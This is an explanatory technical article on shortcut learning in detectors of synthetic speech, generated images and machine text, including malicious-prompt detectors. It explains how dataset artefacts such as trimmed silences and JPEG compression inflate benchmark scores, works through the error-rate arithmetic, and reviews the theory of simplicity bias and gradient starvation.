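# Shortcut learning on dataset artefacts in benchmark-trained AI detectors

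## What detectors, benchmarks and shortcuts are

ASVspoof 2019 is a public collection of genuine and fake speech that researchers use to train and compare detectors of synthetic voices. Its genuine clips tend to begin and end with longer silences than its fake ones. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) showed that a small neural network could classify most of the clips correctly using only the length of the opening silence.

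A detector is a trained classifier that scores a file, a text or the output of a language model for one target property, such as being machine-made or being an attack. A dataset artefact is a regularity, such as the length of a silence, that comes from how people recorded, processed or collected the data rather than from the target property. A shortcut is a detector's reliance on an artefact that predicts the label in the benchmark but not elsewhere. The detector's published score can then be excellent but a poor guide to how it will do on a voice message from a stranger.

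### How a benchmark detector is made

Researchers build and test detectors for speech, images, video and text in much the same way. They collect examples of two classes, for instance photographs and the output of a generator (any system that produces synthetic content of these kinds), label each file, and randomly divide the files into a training set and a test set. A training algorithm adjusts the detector until its scores match the labels in the training set. The researchers then run the finished detector on the test set and publish the results. The labelled collection, with its fixed division and scoring rule, is the benchmark. Speech researchers call the two classes bona fide, meaning genuine human recordings, and spoofed, meaning synthetic, converted or replayed ones.

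Five benchmarks turn up again and again:

- ASVspoof is a series of speech challenges that began in 2015. The 2019 edition uses studio recordings, the 2021 edition adds telephone lines and compression, and for the fifth Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, switched to crowdsourced speech from a corpus of more than 4,000 speakers.
- In-the-Wild holds 37.9 hours of genuine and fake audio of 58 politicians and celebrities. Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, gathered it from social networks and video platforms to test detectors trained on other data.
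- FaceForensics++ starts from 1,000 YouTube videos of faces, which Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019), in *FaceForensics++*, altered with face-swapping and expression-transfer software. The final version, as *Deep Face Forgery Detection* (2020) describes it, has 4,000 manipulated videos from four methods, at three levels of compression.
- GenImage, from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *GenImage*, sets the 1.33 million photographs of the ImageNet collection against 1.35 million pictures from eight generators.
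- M4 is a collection of human and machine text in seven languages, for which Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, used six language models. A public competition, SemEval-2024 Task 8, builds on it.

Test files are drawn at random so that they are new but otherwise typical of the training files, which makes them typical in accidental respects too. Suppose that 90% of the genuine clips in a collection open with a long silence and only 10% of the fakes do. If the clips are split at random into training and test halves, each half keeps roughly those proportions. The rule "long silence means genuine" is then right on about 90% of the clips in both halves. On clips from a source where half of each class opens with a long silence, the same rule is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Collecting ten times as many clips in the same way would not change these results.

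Some benchmark builders do more than shuffle their data into training and evaluation parts. ASVspoof 2019 has six synthesis and voice-conversion systems in its training part and 13 others in its evaluation part, according to *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026), which still uses it as the main training data. The speakers differ as well. This stops a detector from scoring well by memorising a voice or the quirks of one synthesiser, but the detector can still rely on features that the parts share. Müller and colleagues note in their In-the-Wild study that every part of ASVspoof 2019 comes from one studio corpus, VCTK. They added the evaluation part to the training data of the detector that had done best on In-the-Wild. This gave it many more synthesis systems to learn from, and its error rate on In-the-Wild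 fell from 33.9% to 33.1%.

A near-perfect score is therefore hard to interpret. On Reddit answers from M4, six human annotators averaged 77% accuracy at telling ChatGPT's answers from people's, while XLM-R, a language model that the M4 team had fine-tuned to do this, reached 99.6%. XLM-R may detect real statistical marks that people cannot see, or some of its accuracy may come from formatting. A test set drawn from the same data would give 99.6% in both cases.

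### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector returns a score, and someone has to choose a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. If a higher score means more suspicion, the detector flags everything above the threshold and passes everything below it. The miss rate is the share of positive cases, such as fakes or attacks, that pass. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases, such as genuine files or harmless prompts, that the detector flags.

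A detector might give five fake clips scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35, and five genuine clips scores of 0.65, 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.7 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the value at which the two rates are equal, here 20%. The AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a fake, scores above a random negative one. Five fakes and five genuine clips make 25 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Chance performance is an EER of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5, while a perfect detector has an EER of 0% and an AUROC of 1.

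Detectors sometimes do worse than chance. In the 2022 tests on In-the-Wild, one version of a convolutional network called LCNN had an EER of 91%. Reversing its classifications would have reduced that to about 9%. The network separated the two classes quite well but tended to label genuine clips as fake and fake clips as genuine, which suggests that something typical of genuine clips in ASVspoof was typical of fakes in the new data.

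Many speech papers treat genuine speech as the positive class, which can confuse newcomers. In *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018), a miss is a genuine speaker whom the system rejects. In *AUDETER* (2025), which introduces a large speech dataset, a high score likewise means that the speech is real. The EER is the same under either convention.

The EER has two weaknesses outside a benchmark. Finding the point where the two error rates meet requires the test set's labels, which nobody has in real use. The EER also gives both errors equal weight, however rare fakes are. Kinnunen and colleagues thought this made it ill-suited to telephone banking, where nearly all callers are genuine. Suppose 5% of calls are fake, the share that the organisers of ASVspoof 5 assume, and the detector's EER is 5%. Out of 2,000 calls, it catches 95 of the 100 fakes but also flags 95 of the 1,900 genuine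 calls, so half of its alarms are false. ASVspoof 5 therefore ranks stand-alone detectors by a cost function that accounts for how serious each error is and the expected share of fakes.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is usually defined as a decision rule that works on a network's training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended solution still works. This definition comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which distinguishes shortcuts from the many rules that fail even on the training data and from overfitted rules, which fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind.

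Their toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. Testing on a random split of the same data can't show which rule the network learned, because all of them work on both parts. When the researchers tested the network on pictures without the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

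For a detector of synthetic media, the counterpart of shape is a generation trace, a mark that the synthesis process leaves in its output, such as the phase irregularities from a vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform in many speech synthesisers. The analogy is imperfect because the traces of one generator may be missing from the output of the next. A detector that has learned them will then do well on the benchmark and fail elsewhere, which is also a shortcut by the wording of Geirhos and colleagues. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* (2023) leans towards this broad usage and calls features specific to one synthesis method unwanted. The narrower usage, which keeps the word for dataset artefacts, is more practical because the remedies differ. Researchers can remove a known artefact from the training files, but cleaning those files cannot add the traces of a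 generator they do not cover.

An artefact in the files is also only an opportunity. Whether a given detector uses it is a further question and takes further evidence.

### Where artefacts come from

Some artefacts come from the recording or from the channel, which is everything that alters the signal between source and file, such as the microphone, telephone line, codec and compression. The silences in ASVspoof 2019 are an example. Developers of speech synthesisers usually trim silence from their training data because pauses of arbitrary length add uncertainty to the training, so their systems produce clips that start immediately, while human recordings keep their pauses. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) still treats this difference as a known bias of the dataset.

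File format and processing are another source, and the best-documented case is in images. The photographs in GenImage come in many sizes and are JPEG files, a format that discards detail and leaves characteristic marks. The generated pictures are PNG files, which lose no detail, in four fixed square sizes from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six image datasets and found a similar difference in compression in all of them. The makers of one had saved their photographs again as PNG, but a lossless copy of a JPEG keeps the marks of the first compression. In text, Wang and colleagues warned while building M4 that runs of blank lines and bullet points in machine output could help a detector and keep it from learning anything more general. That case is less clear-cut because language models do produce bullet points, though a change of prompt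 can remove them.

Collectors also choose what the files are about and who appears in them. GenImage balances subject matter by using the same 1,000 category names for real and generated images. CommunityAI, part of a different image benchmark, does not. Its makers found real images through photography hashtags and generated ones through AI-art hashtags, according to *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). People who post under those tags probably favour different subjects, so a detector could partly separate the two classes by recognising the subject. The evidence on faces conflicts. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that deepfake detectors learn the identities of the people pictured, and they blame this for poor results on new data. *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?* found that detectors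 did little or no better on unseen data when it showed the same people as the training data, but did better when it used the same synthesis method. Both findings can be right, because a network may represent identity without relying on it much.

Source identity becomes an artefact when a whole dataset holds only one class. Detectors of malicious prompts, which screen the input a language model receives from people and documents, are typically trained on many datasets pooled together. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 17 datasets for testing, of which six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. The e-mails in the Enron corpus are all harmless, for example, so a detector can label them correctly from any feature that marks a text as an Enron e-mail. An ordinary split puts texts from every source in both the training and test sets, so this shortcut raises the detector's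 test score. Geirhos and colleagues retell a well-known similar case from medicine, in which a network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did reasonably well by combining that with how common pneumonia was there.

### Three reasons for failure on new data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Shortcuts are one reason scores drop after a shift, because the artefact the detector relied on is missing from the new files or now appears with the other class.

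A changed channel can lower a detector's accuracy even if the detector learned no shortcut, because compression and noise destroy evidence that every detector needs. Rössler and colleagues asked 143 participants, mostly computer science students, to pick out manipulated faces, and their accuracy fell from 72% on raw video to 61% on heavily compressed video. The participants had not been trained on the benchmark, so they could not have been relying on its artefacts. Rubio and colleagues reserve the term "domain shift" for losses like this, which affect almost any model and do not show that it learned the wrong features.

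The remaining reason is that a new generator may leave different traces from the old ones. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It was right on 99.9% of test images from that generator but only 54.9% of those in the Midjourney set, where guessing gives 50%. Different traces could explain the drop, but image size may also contribute. The same network scored 98.2% on a third generator, Wukong, whose pictures are 512 pixels square like Stable Diffusion's, while Midjourney's are 1,024. Grommelt and colleagues noticed that detectors tend to transfer better between generators with similar output sizes. Size doesn't explain every failure, though, because a detector trained on GLIDE scores 51.0% on VQDM even though both generators produce 256-pixel pictures.

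Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, tried to take such losses apart. Write E(A→B) for the EER of a detector trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. Then

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(B→B) − E(A→A)] + [E(A→B) − E(B→B)]

The first bracket, which they call hardness, is how much worse a detector does on B after training on B than on A after training on A. The second, difference, is how much worse it does on B after training on A instead of B. They used ASVspoof 2019 as A and trimmed the silences from all the data beforehand, so detectors couldn't use the best-known shortcut. For a detector called RawNet2, the EER was 40.6 percentage points higher on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof 2019, with hardness contributing −6.4 points and difference 47.0. On the part of ASVspoof 2021 that keeps the synthesis systems but changes the channel, the increase was 15.3 points, and difference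 again accounted for all of it.

So the new fakes were not harder for a detector trained on similar ones. But the measured difference can combine the effects of an artefact that is no longer present, an unfamiliar channel and a new generator. The hardness estimate may also be too low, because E(B→B) comes from an 80/20 split within B. If In-the-Wild has artefacts of its own, they appear in both the training and test data and make the detector trained there look better than it is.

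## Why training picks up the artefact

Many things shape an audio file, and only some of them have to do with whether a machine made the voice. Rubio and colleagues arranged them in a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its nodes are:

- M, the mechanism that produced the speech. It is either a human vocal tract or a system for text-to-speech or voice conversion.
- S, the true class, bona fide or spoofed, which M settles. The label in a corpus is somebody's decision under that corpus's rules, so it stands in for S and isn't a direct measurement of it.
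- Z, the intrinsic traces that synthesis leaves in the signal however a particular system is built. Their example is phase irregularities from a vocoder.
- C_d, the incidental traits of a pipeline, such as unnatural silences or a fixed peak volume. These also come from M, but they reflect a developer's choices and not the nature of synthetic speech.
- C_i, channel effects such as codecs and telephone lines, which do not depend on M and touch both classes alike.
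- x, the waveform, which Z, C_d and C_i together shape.
- Ẑ, the representation, meaning the list of numbers that the detector's network computes from x. The verdict, Ŝ, depends on Ẑ.

Researchers can observe x, S and Ŝ, and have to infer the rest.

An ideal detector would satisfy Ẑ ⊥ (C_d, C_i) | Z, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "given". Among clips with the same intrinsic traces, the representation would not vary with the pipeline's characteristics or with the channel. Real detectors cannot fully meet this condition, because heavy compression can mask the traces and so change what any network extracts.

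Rubio and colleagues speak of a "confounded shortcut dependency" on C_d when two conditions hold together:

1. C_d ⊥̸ S | D_train. In the training corpus, the incidental trait and the class are associated.
2. Ẑ ⊥̸ C_d | Z. Among clips with the same intrinsic traces, the representation still varies with the incidental trait.

The association between opening silence and class is confounded because the mechanism that produced a clip causes both. A corpus with only a few mechanisms therefore links the two, even though a long opening silence does not make a clip genuine. On speech from other mechanisms, the link can vanish or reverse. Failure on new data is a symptom of the dependency, not part of its definition, so the dependency can go unnoticed while the detector's input resembles the training corpus.

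The same operation can be C_i in one dataset and act as C_d in another. JPEG compression is a channel effect when it applies equally to real and generated images. In GenImage, only the photographs had been compressed, so compression became a cue to the class, even though the difference came from how the dataset was assembled and not from any generator. The graph for images therefore needs an extra arrow from the collection process.

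*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with software that picks an algorithm for a given problem, uses a stricter definition than Rubio and colleagues, who require only an association. It calls a feature spurious only if, during training, the feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. The two definitions give different results when the generation traces alone determine the class. The silence then adds no information, so under the stricter definition there is no shortcut to learn. Experiments described below show that networks can rely on such redundant cues anyway, so the looser definition seems better for detectors.

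### Two cues in one detector

Suppose a detector measures two cues in every clip, an artefact and a generation trace. Within each class, the cues are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The average fake scores 3 units higher than the average genuine clip on the artefact, but only 1 unit higher on the trace.

For data like these, the best linear detector weights each cue by the gap between its class means divided by its variance, which gives

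score = 3 × artefact + 1 × trace

The average scores of the two classes then differ by 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. The score's variance within a class is 3² + 1² = 10, so its standard deviation is √10 ≈ 3.16, and the classes lie 10/√10 ≈ 3.16 standard deviations apart.

When two normal distributions of equal spread lie d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (The √2 is there because the AUROC compares two random clips, and the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one.) Here that is Φ(2.24) = 0.987. The same formula gives the other entries in this table:

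| Detector | AUROC on the benchmark | Artefact no longer differs | Artefact reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, weighted 3 to 1 | 0.987 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Artefact only | 0.983 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Trace only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On the benchmark, adding the trace to the artefact improves the AUROC by only 0.004. If the artefact stops differing between the classes, the gap between the average scores shrinks from 10 to 1, but the standard deviation stays at √10 because the artefact still varies from clip to clip and still has a weight of 3. The combined detector then has an AUROC of 0.59, whereas the trace alone would give 0.76, because the artefact now adds only noise.

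If the artefact is reversed, so that genuine clips now have the higher values, the gap is −9 + 1 = −8, and the AUROC falls to 0.04. The equal error rate is then about 90%, close to the 91% of the LCNN network on In-the-Wild. A reversed cue can therefore produce an error rate this high even in a detector that has also learned something real, though the match doesn't prove that a reversed cue caused the LCNN result.

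Training worked as intended here, because it found the linear weighting that scored highest on the benchmark. A developer who wanted the trace-only detector would have had to accept a drop in score from 0.987 to 0.76.

### Why gradient training favours the easier cue

The detector in the example relies on the artefact exactly as much as the benchmark data justify, but neural networks can rely on it more. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same set-up, with two normally distributed cues of unit variance (though correlated ones) and the best linear rule for comparison. They varied separately how well a cue predicts the label and how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. Linear models stayed close to the best rule. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias towards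 the more available cue, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. In one set of runs, the core cue predicted 90% of labels and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input, and the networks relied on it more than the best rule did. The length of a silence is presumably much more available than a vocoder's phase irregularities.

This tendency is usually called simplicity bias. Researchers had mostly welcomed it as a reason why large networks generalise instead of memorising, until Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how extreme it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. In one experiment, they stacked two pictures into one image, with a handwritten 0 above a car for the first class and a handwritten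 1 above a truck for the second. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the vehicles at random made no difference to their output. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no other cue.

In another experiment, the simple cue could predict the label at most 95% of the time, while each of several complex cues predicted it perfectly. The networks still used only the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy. When the simple cue was removed, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex cues and reached 100%.

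Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a much narrower case. The network has one hidden layer, and training adjusts only the weights that lead into it. In the data, one cue separates the classes with a single threshold, another needs two thresholds because one class lies on both sides of the other, and the rest is noise. After a few steps of gradient descent, the weights on the first cue are large, while those on the second have barely moved from their random starting values.

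The best-known explanation for why training can fail to pick up a learnable cue is gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, each training example's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin, a measure of how confidently the network puts it in the right class. At the start of training, m is about 0 and the factor is about 0.5. Once an easy cue has raised the margin to 5, the factor is 0.007, about 75 times smaller. The example may still contain many generation traces, but it now does little to change the weights that would detect them.

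*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proved this as a theorem. Let s₁ > s₂ be the strengths of two features, and let z₂* be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, which means that strengthening the dominant feature makes the network less responsive to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network whose output is nearly linear in its parameters, two classes, and two slightly coupled features. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity with availability, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two causes the effect. Starvation is harmless, even useful, if the dominant feature is just as reliable in deployment, because it keeps the network from fitting weak and accidental patterns.

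A model can learn a shortcut even when the data contains a perfect generation trace. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a linear model. In the data, one input equals the label, a second input, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and 298 more inputs are noise. A linear model can reach zero error from the first input alone. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but on new examples it was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not.

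On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. A large input needs only a small weight to produce a given margin, so relying on the shortcut lets the model handle 90% of the examples while keeping its weights small. The model then memorises the exceptions from their noise. The theorem requires that the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, that there are enough noise inputs to memorise them with, and that the shortcut is large enough. It does not require the model to have more parameters than examples, a condition that many earlier accounts had blamed for shortcut learning. To test this explanation, the researchers designed losses that stop favouring ever larger margins, and these reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language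 tasks.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most complete proof so far that a nonlinear network favours a shortcut. The real signal in the paper's data is whether two inputs are equal, which neither input reveals by itself, and the shortcut is a third input that nearly always matches the label. During ordinary training of a two-layer network, both features grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a large head start, and once the margins are large, they suppress the signal's growth. With a number of examples that would be enough to learn the signal if the shortcut were absent, the trained network almost always predicts the label the shortcut indicates, so it is almost always wrong when the shortcut and the true label disagree.

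The proof holds only if the shortcut has almost no exceptions and their share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network later learned the signal in a separate group of units, though it also kept the shortcut. So a benchmark where a few per cent of the files break the pattern may be much less harmful than one where none do.

### Why more data and better scores do not help

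More clips of the same kind make the estimated weights more precise, but in the two-cue example the weights converge on the problematic ratio of 3 to 1. Rubio and colleagues found a real case when they added the training part of ASVspoof 5 to an existing corpus. That part keeps the silence differences that the evaluation part removes, and the larger corpus was more biased than the old one.

Adding clips in which the artefact has the same average in both classes can help. If a developer adds as many of these as there are original clips, with that average halfway between the two old ones, the linear rule that best separates the pooled classes weights the two cues about equally. Its AUROC on clips without the artefact then rises from 0.59 to about 0.7.

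There is one situation in which more of the same does work. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The cost of a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N the number of examples, and D the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. If a complex rule takes 900 bits more to describe than a simple one but saves 0.3 bits per label, it becomes the better choice at 3,000 examples. A shortcut with many exceptions should therefore lose out to a more predictive generation trace once the dataset is large enough.

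Under the same formula, more data can also move a network from a robust cue to a shortcut. This happens when the more predictive rule is one that identifies each example's source, because a large enough dataset makes that rule worth learning. This seems the more worrying case for detectors of malicious prompts, because their training data often pool sources that each contain a single class, and every additional source signature is another pattern that becomes worth learning with enough data. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, their theory assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate cues, and real detectors probably blend them.

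Whether more data will help therefore depends on how well the generation trace predicts the label without the artefact, which an ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure. As in the stars and moons example, detectors that give the same verdicts on a random split get the same score, whatever cues they use. A larger test set only makes the estimate of that score more precise.

The score can favour the wrong detector. In the table above, the artefact-only detector scores 0.983 and the trace-only detector 0.76, so any leaderboard would rank the artefact-only detector higher. Choosing settings on held-out files from the same collection has a similar effect. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves, for a form of linear regression, that setting the penalty on large weights slightly below the value that minimises test loss reduces reliance on the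 spurious feature. Somebody tuning for the score would not make that change, because it raises the test loss. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay and kept the networks with the best validation accuracy, but those networks still used only the inferior cue.

A mediocre score is no more informative. The linear model of Puli and colleagues is right 90% of the time where the shortcut holds and 30% where it fails. On a random split it would be right about 84% of the time, and a developer might reasonably attribute the remaining errors to a hard task.

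The files in a random split can reveal more than the overall score. Researchers can compare the detector's errors on clips where the silence predicts the right class with its errors on clips where it predicts the wrong one. But this works only if they already suspect the silences and the collection contains enough clips of the second kind.

### Where the theory runs out

The graph relies on someone being able to tell Z from C_d, but its arrows do not distinguish them. Both come from the mechanism, shape the waveform and are associated with the class, so a vocoder's phase irregularities meet the first condition just as trimmed silences do. Separating the two requires a judgement about which marks belong to synthesis itself.

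Researchers disagree about whether silence is an incidental trait or a generation trace. Rubio and colleagues count it as incidental and assume that stretches without speech hold few generation traces. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that silence makes up a smaller share of text-to-speech clips than of genuine ones, which fits their view. But it also found that the content of the silences differs between waveform generators and matters for detecting voice conversion. Any mark a vocoder leaves in the pauses is a generation trace. *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns* goes further and bases detection on pauses. It is probably best to treat the length of silence at the edges of a file, which anyone can trim, separately from what the silence contains and how a speaker pauses within a sentence.

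The difficulty is more general with images. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) observe in *BIAS-ID* that a good recogniser of cows should be indifferent to compression, because compression leaves the cow intact. A detector of generated images, however, has to rely on faint low-level marks from the camera or the generator, and compression and resizing leave or alter marks of the same kind. *BIAS-ID* therefore defines bias by its origin, as an unintended difference between the real and the fake training images. It distinguishes this from a lack of robustness, where a transformation destroys evidence or takes the images outside the range of the training data. The distinction works if one knows the history of the training set.

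Partly generated pictures make the distinction even harder to draw. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) examines whether detectors of inpainting, where a generator fills in one region of a photograph, respond to what was generated or to how the image was processed. Marks across the whole picture are good evidence that the file has been through such a tool, but poor evidence about which part is false. There is a similar dispute over the seam where software blends a new face into a video. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

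Some traces come from the generation process itself but are specific to particular generators. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026) calls reliance on these traces, rather than on ones that generators share, "generative pattern bias". Generator-specific traces have no obvious place in the graph, because Z is supposed to hold regardless of implementation, but they are not accidents of file handling either.

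The theory also does not predict what a particular detector has learned. The proofs concern small or idealised networks and cues that the researchers built in. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious cues in real data are the simple ones.

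Even with identical data, how much a network relies on a shortcut can depend on the training algorithm. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added to each handwritten digit a single bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. Networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied more on the digit's shape, while those trained with Muon, a newer and faster method, relied more on the pixel. With a brighter pixel, Muon had the advantage instead. An easy cue in the files is therefore a reason to suspect that a detector relies on it, but how strong a reason depends on details that differ between detectors.

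Anyone with the corpus can check the first condition by measuring whether a trait differs between the classes. Checking the second, whether the detector's representation encodes the trait, requires access to the detector. Even if the trait is encoded, the verdict may not depend on it. A network might encode the length of every silence and give it no weight in the final score.

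## Finding suspect cues in the data and in the detector

To check a dataset for shortcuts, researchers train a classifier on the suspect cue alone. If the classifier can separate genuine files from fakes, the cue is in the data. To check a trained detector, they map which parts of the input, or which internal features, correlate with its score. The map can suggest that this detector uses the cue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

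### Silence in ASVspoof 2019

Müller and colleagues noticed the uneven silences in ASVspoof 2019 while training ordinary detectors. They trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it had an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation part and 31.1% on the development part, where fewer synthesis systems produce clips with revealingly short silences. The network also worked on the 2021 edition, with EERs of 19.9% on the telephone data and 17.4% on the compressed data.

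The paper also gives the main result as 85% accuracy, but about 90% of the evaluation clips are fake, so labelling every clip as fake would be more accurate. The EER is a better measure because it does not depend on the balance of classes.

Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured the silences again. They counted the opening of a clip as silent for as long as it stayed more than 40 decibels below the clip's loudest moment. The median opening silence in the evaluation part was 0.77 seconds for genuine clips and 0.05 seconds for fakes. Their own silence-only classifier, a logistic regression, had an EER of 23.4%, or 18.8% when they set the silence cut-off at 30 decibels. Such results are best read as a minimum estimate of how informative the cue is, since a better measurement or a more flexible classifier may extract more from it.

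On In-the-Wild, the silence-only classifiers did about as well as chance or worse, with EERs between 49% and 58%. The median opening silence in that dataset is zero for genuine clips and 0.24 seconds for fakes, the reverse of the pattern in ASVspoof 2019. Testing a cue on its own can also give reason to doubt that it matters. Many detectors need inputs of fixed length, so their developers pad short clips with zeros, and the amount of padding might have revealed whether a clip was genuine or fake. A classifier that used only the amount of padding had an EER of 42% to 49%, so this cue is weak at best.

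To find out whether full detectors need the silence, Müller and colleagues trained three networks on untouched clips, on clips without their opening and closing silences, and on random excerpts of 2.4 seconds, which usually miss the edges. They also trained RawNet2, an official baseline of the 2021 challenge, with and without the silences. The EERs on the evaluation part were:

| Detector | Untouched clips | Silence trimmed | Random excerpts |
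|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% | 20.0% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% |
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% | not tested |

Without reliable access to the silence, the three networks did worse than the tiny one that received only the length of the silence. On the development part, whose fakes come from the same six systems as the training fakes, the CNN had an EER of 0.7% even with the silences trimmed. So it had learned to recognise the synthesis systems it was trained on, but much of its success with new ones apparently depended on silence.

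Trimming also removes any evidence of synthesis in the silences, so even a detector that had learned no shortcuts could do worse. One way to separate the two effects is to trim only the test clips, then compare the result with that of a detector retrained on trimmed clips. When Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test clips for an LSTM trained on untouched audio, its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. An LSTM trained and tested on trimmed clips had an EER of 27.3%. Retraining therefore recovered about 8 of the 28 points, and the other 20 reflect lost information that retraining did not replace.

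Elabid and Arar ran all four combinations on WavLM Base, a speech encoder, which is a large network that turns audio into numerical features and that its developers had trained on ordinary speech. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on the features from each of its 12 layers. These are the EERs for the fourth layer on ASVspoof 2019, with one of their two ways of averaging the features over time:

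| | Tested with silence | Tested on trimmed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Trained on trimmed clips | 5.4% | 6.0% |

The classifier trained with silence loses 6.3 points when the silence is removed, while the one trained on trimmed clips loses 0.6. The same contrast appears at every layer but varies in size. On In-the-Wild, trimming both the training and test clips reduced the EER at most layers. Many of these gains are within the margin of error because that dataset has only 54 speakers in each class.

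Müller and colleagues also gave their three networks the length of the silence as an extra input alongside the untrimmed audio. This made no difference, and they presume that the networks could already extract the length from the audio. That result alone would fit equally well with networks that did not use the length, but the trimming experiments make their explanation much more likely.

### Naming the dataset an image came from

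Somebody has to suspect the silences before they train a silence-only classifier. A broader test is to train a network to identify which dataset a file came from, without specifying which cues to use. Torralba and Efros (2011) ran this test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* on 12 image collections that computer-vision researchers used at the time. Their classifier named the right collection 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Some of that success came from subject matter, since some collections specialised in particular scenes or objects. But a classifier still did far better than chance when all the pictures were of cars.

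Larger and more varied collections have not solved the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and three collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp, each meant to cover a wide range of subjects. The network identified the right source for 84.7% of new images, against 33% for guessing. As a control, they drew three random samples from one collection and labelled them as different datasets. A network could memorise the training images but could not tell which sample new ones came from, so the differences between the real collections are systematic. Networks could still identify the source when the researchers blurred the images or added noise, so these differences are not all faint marks of file processing.

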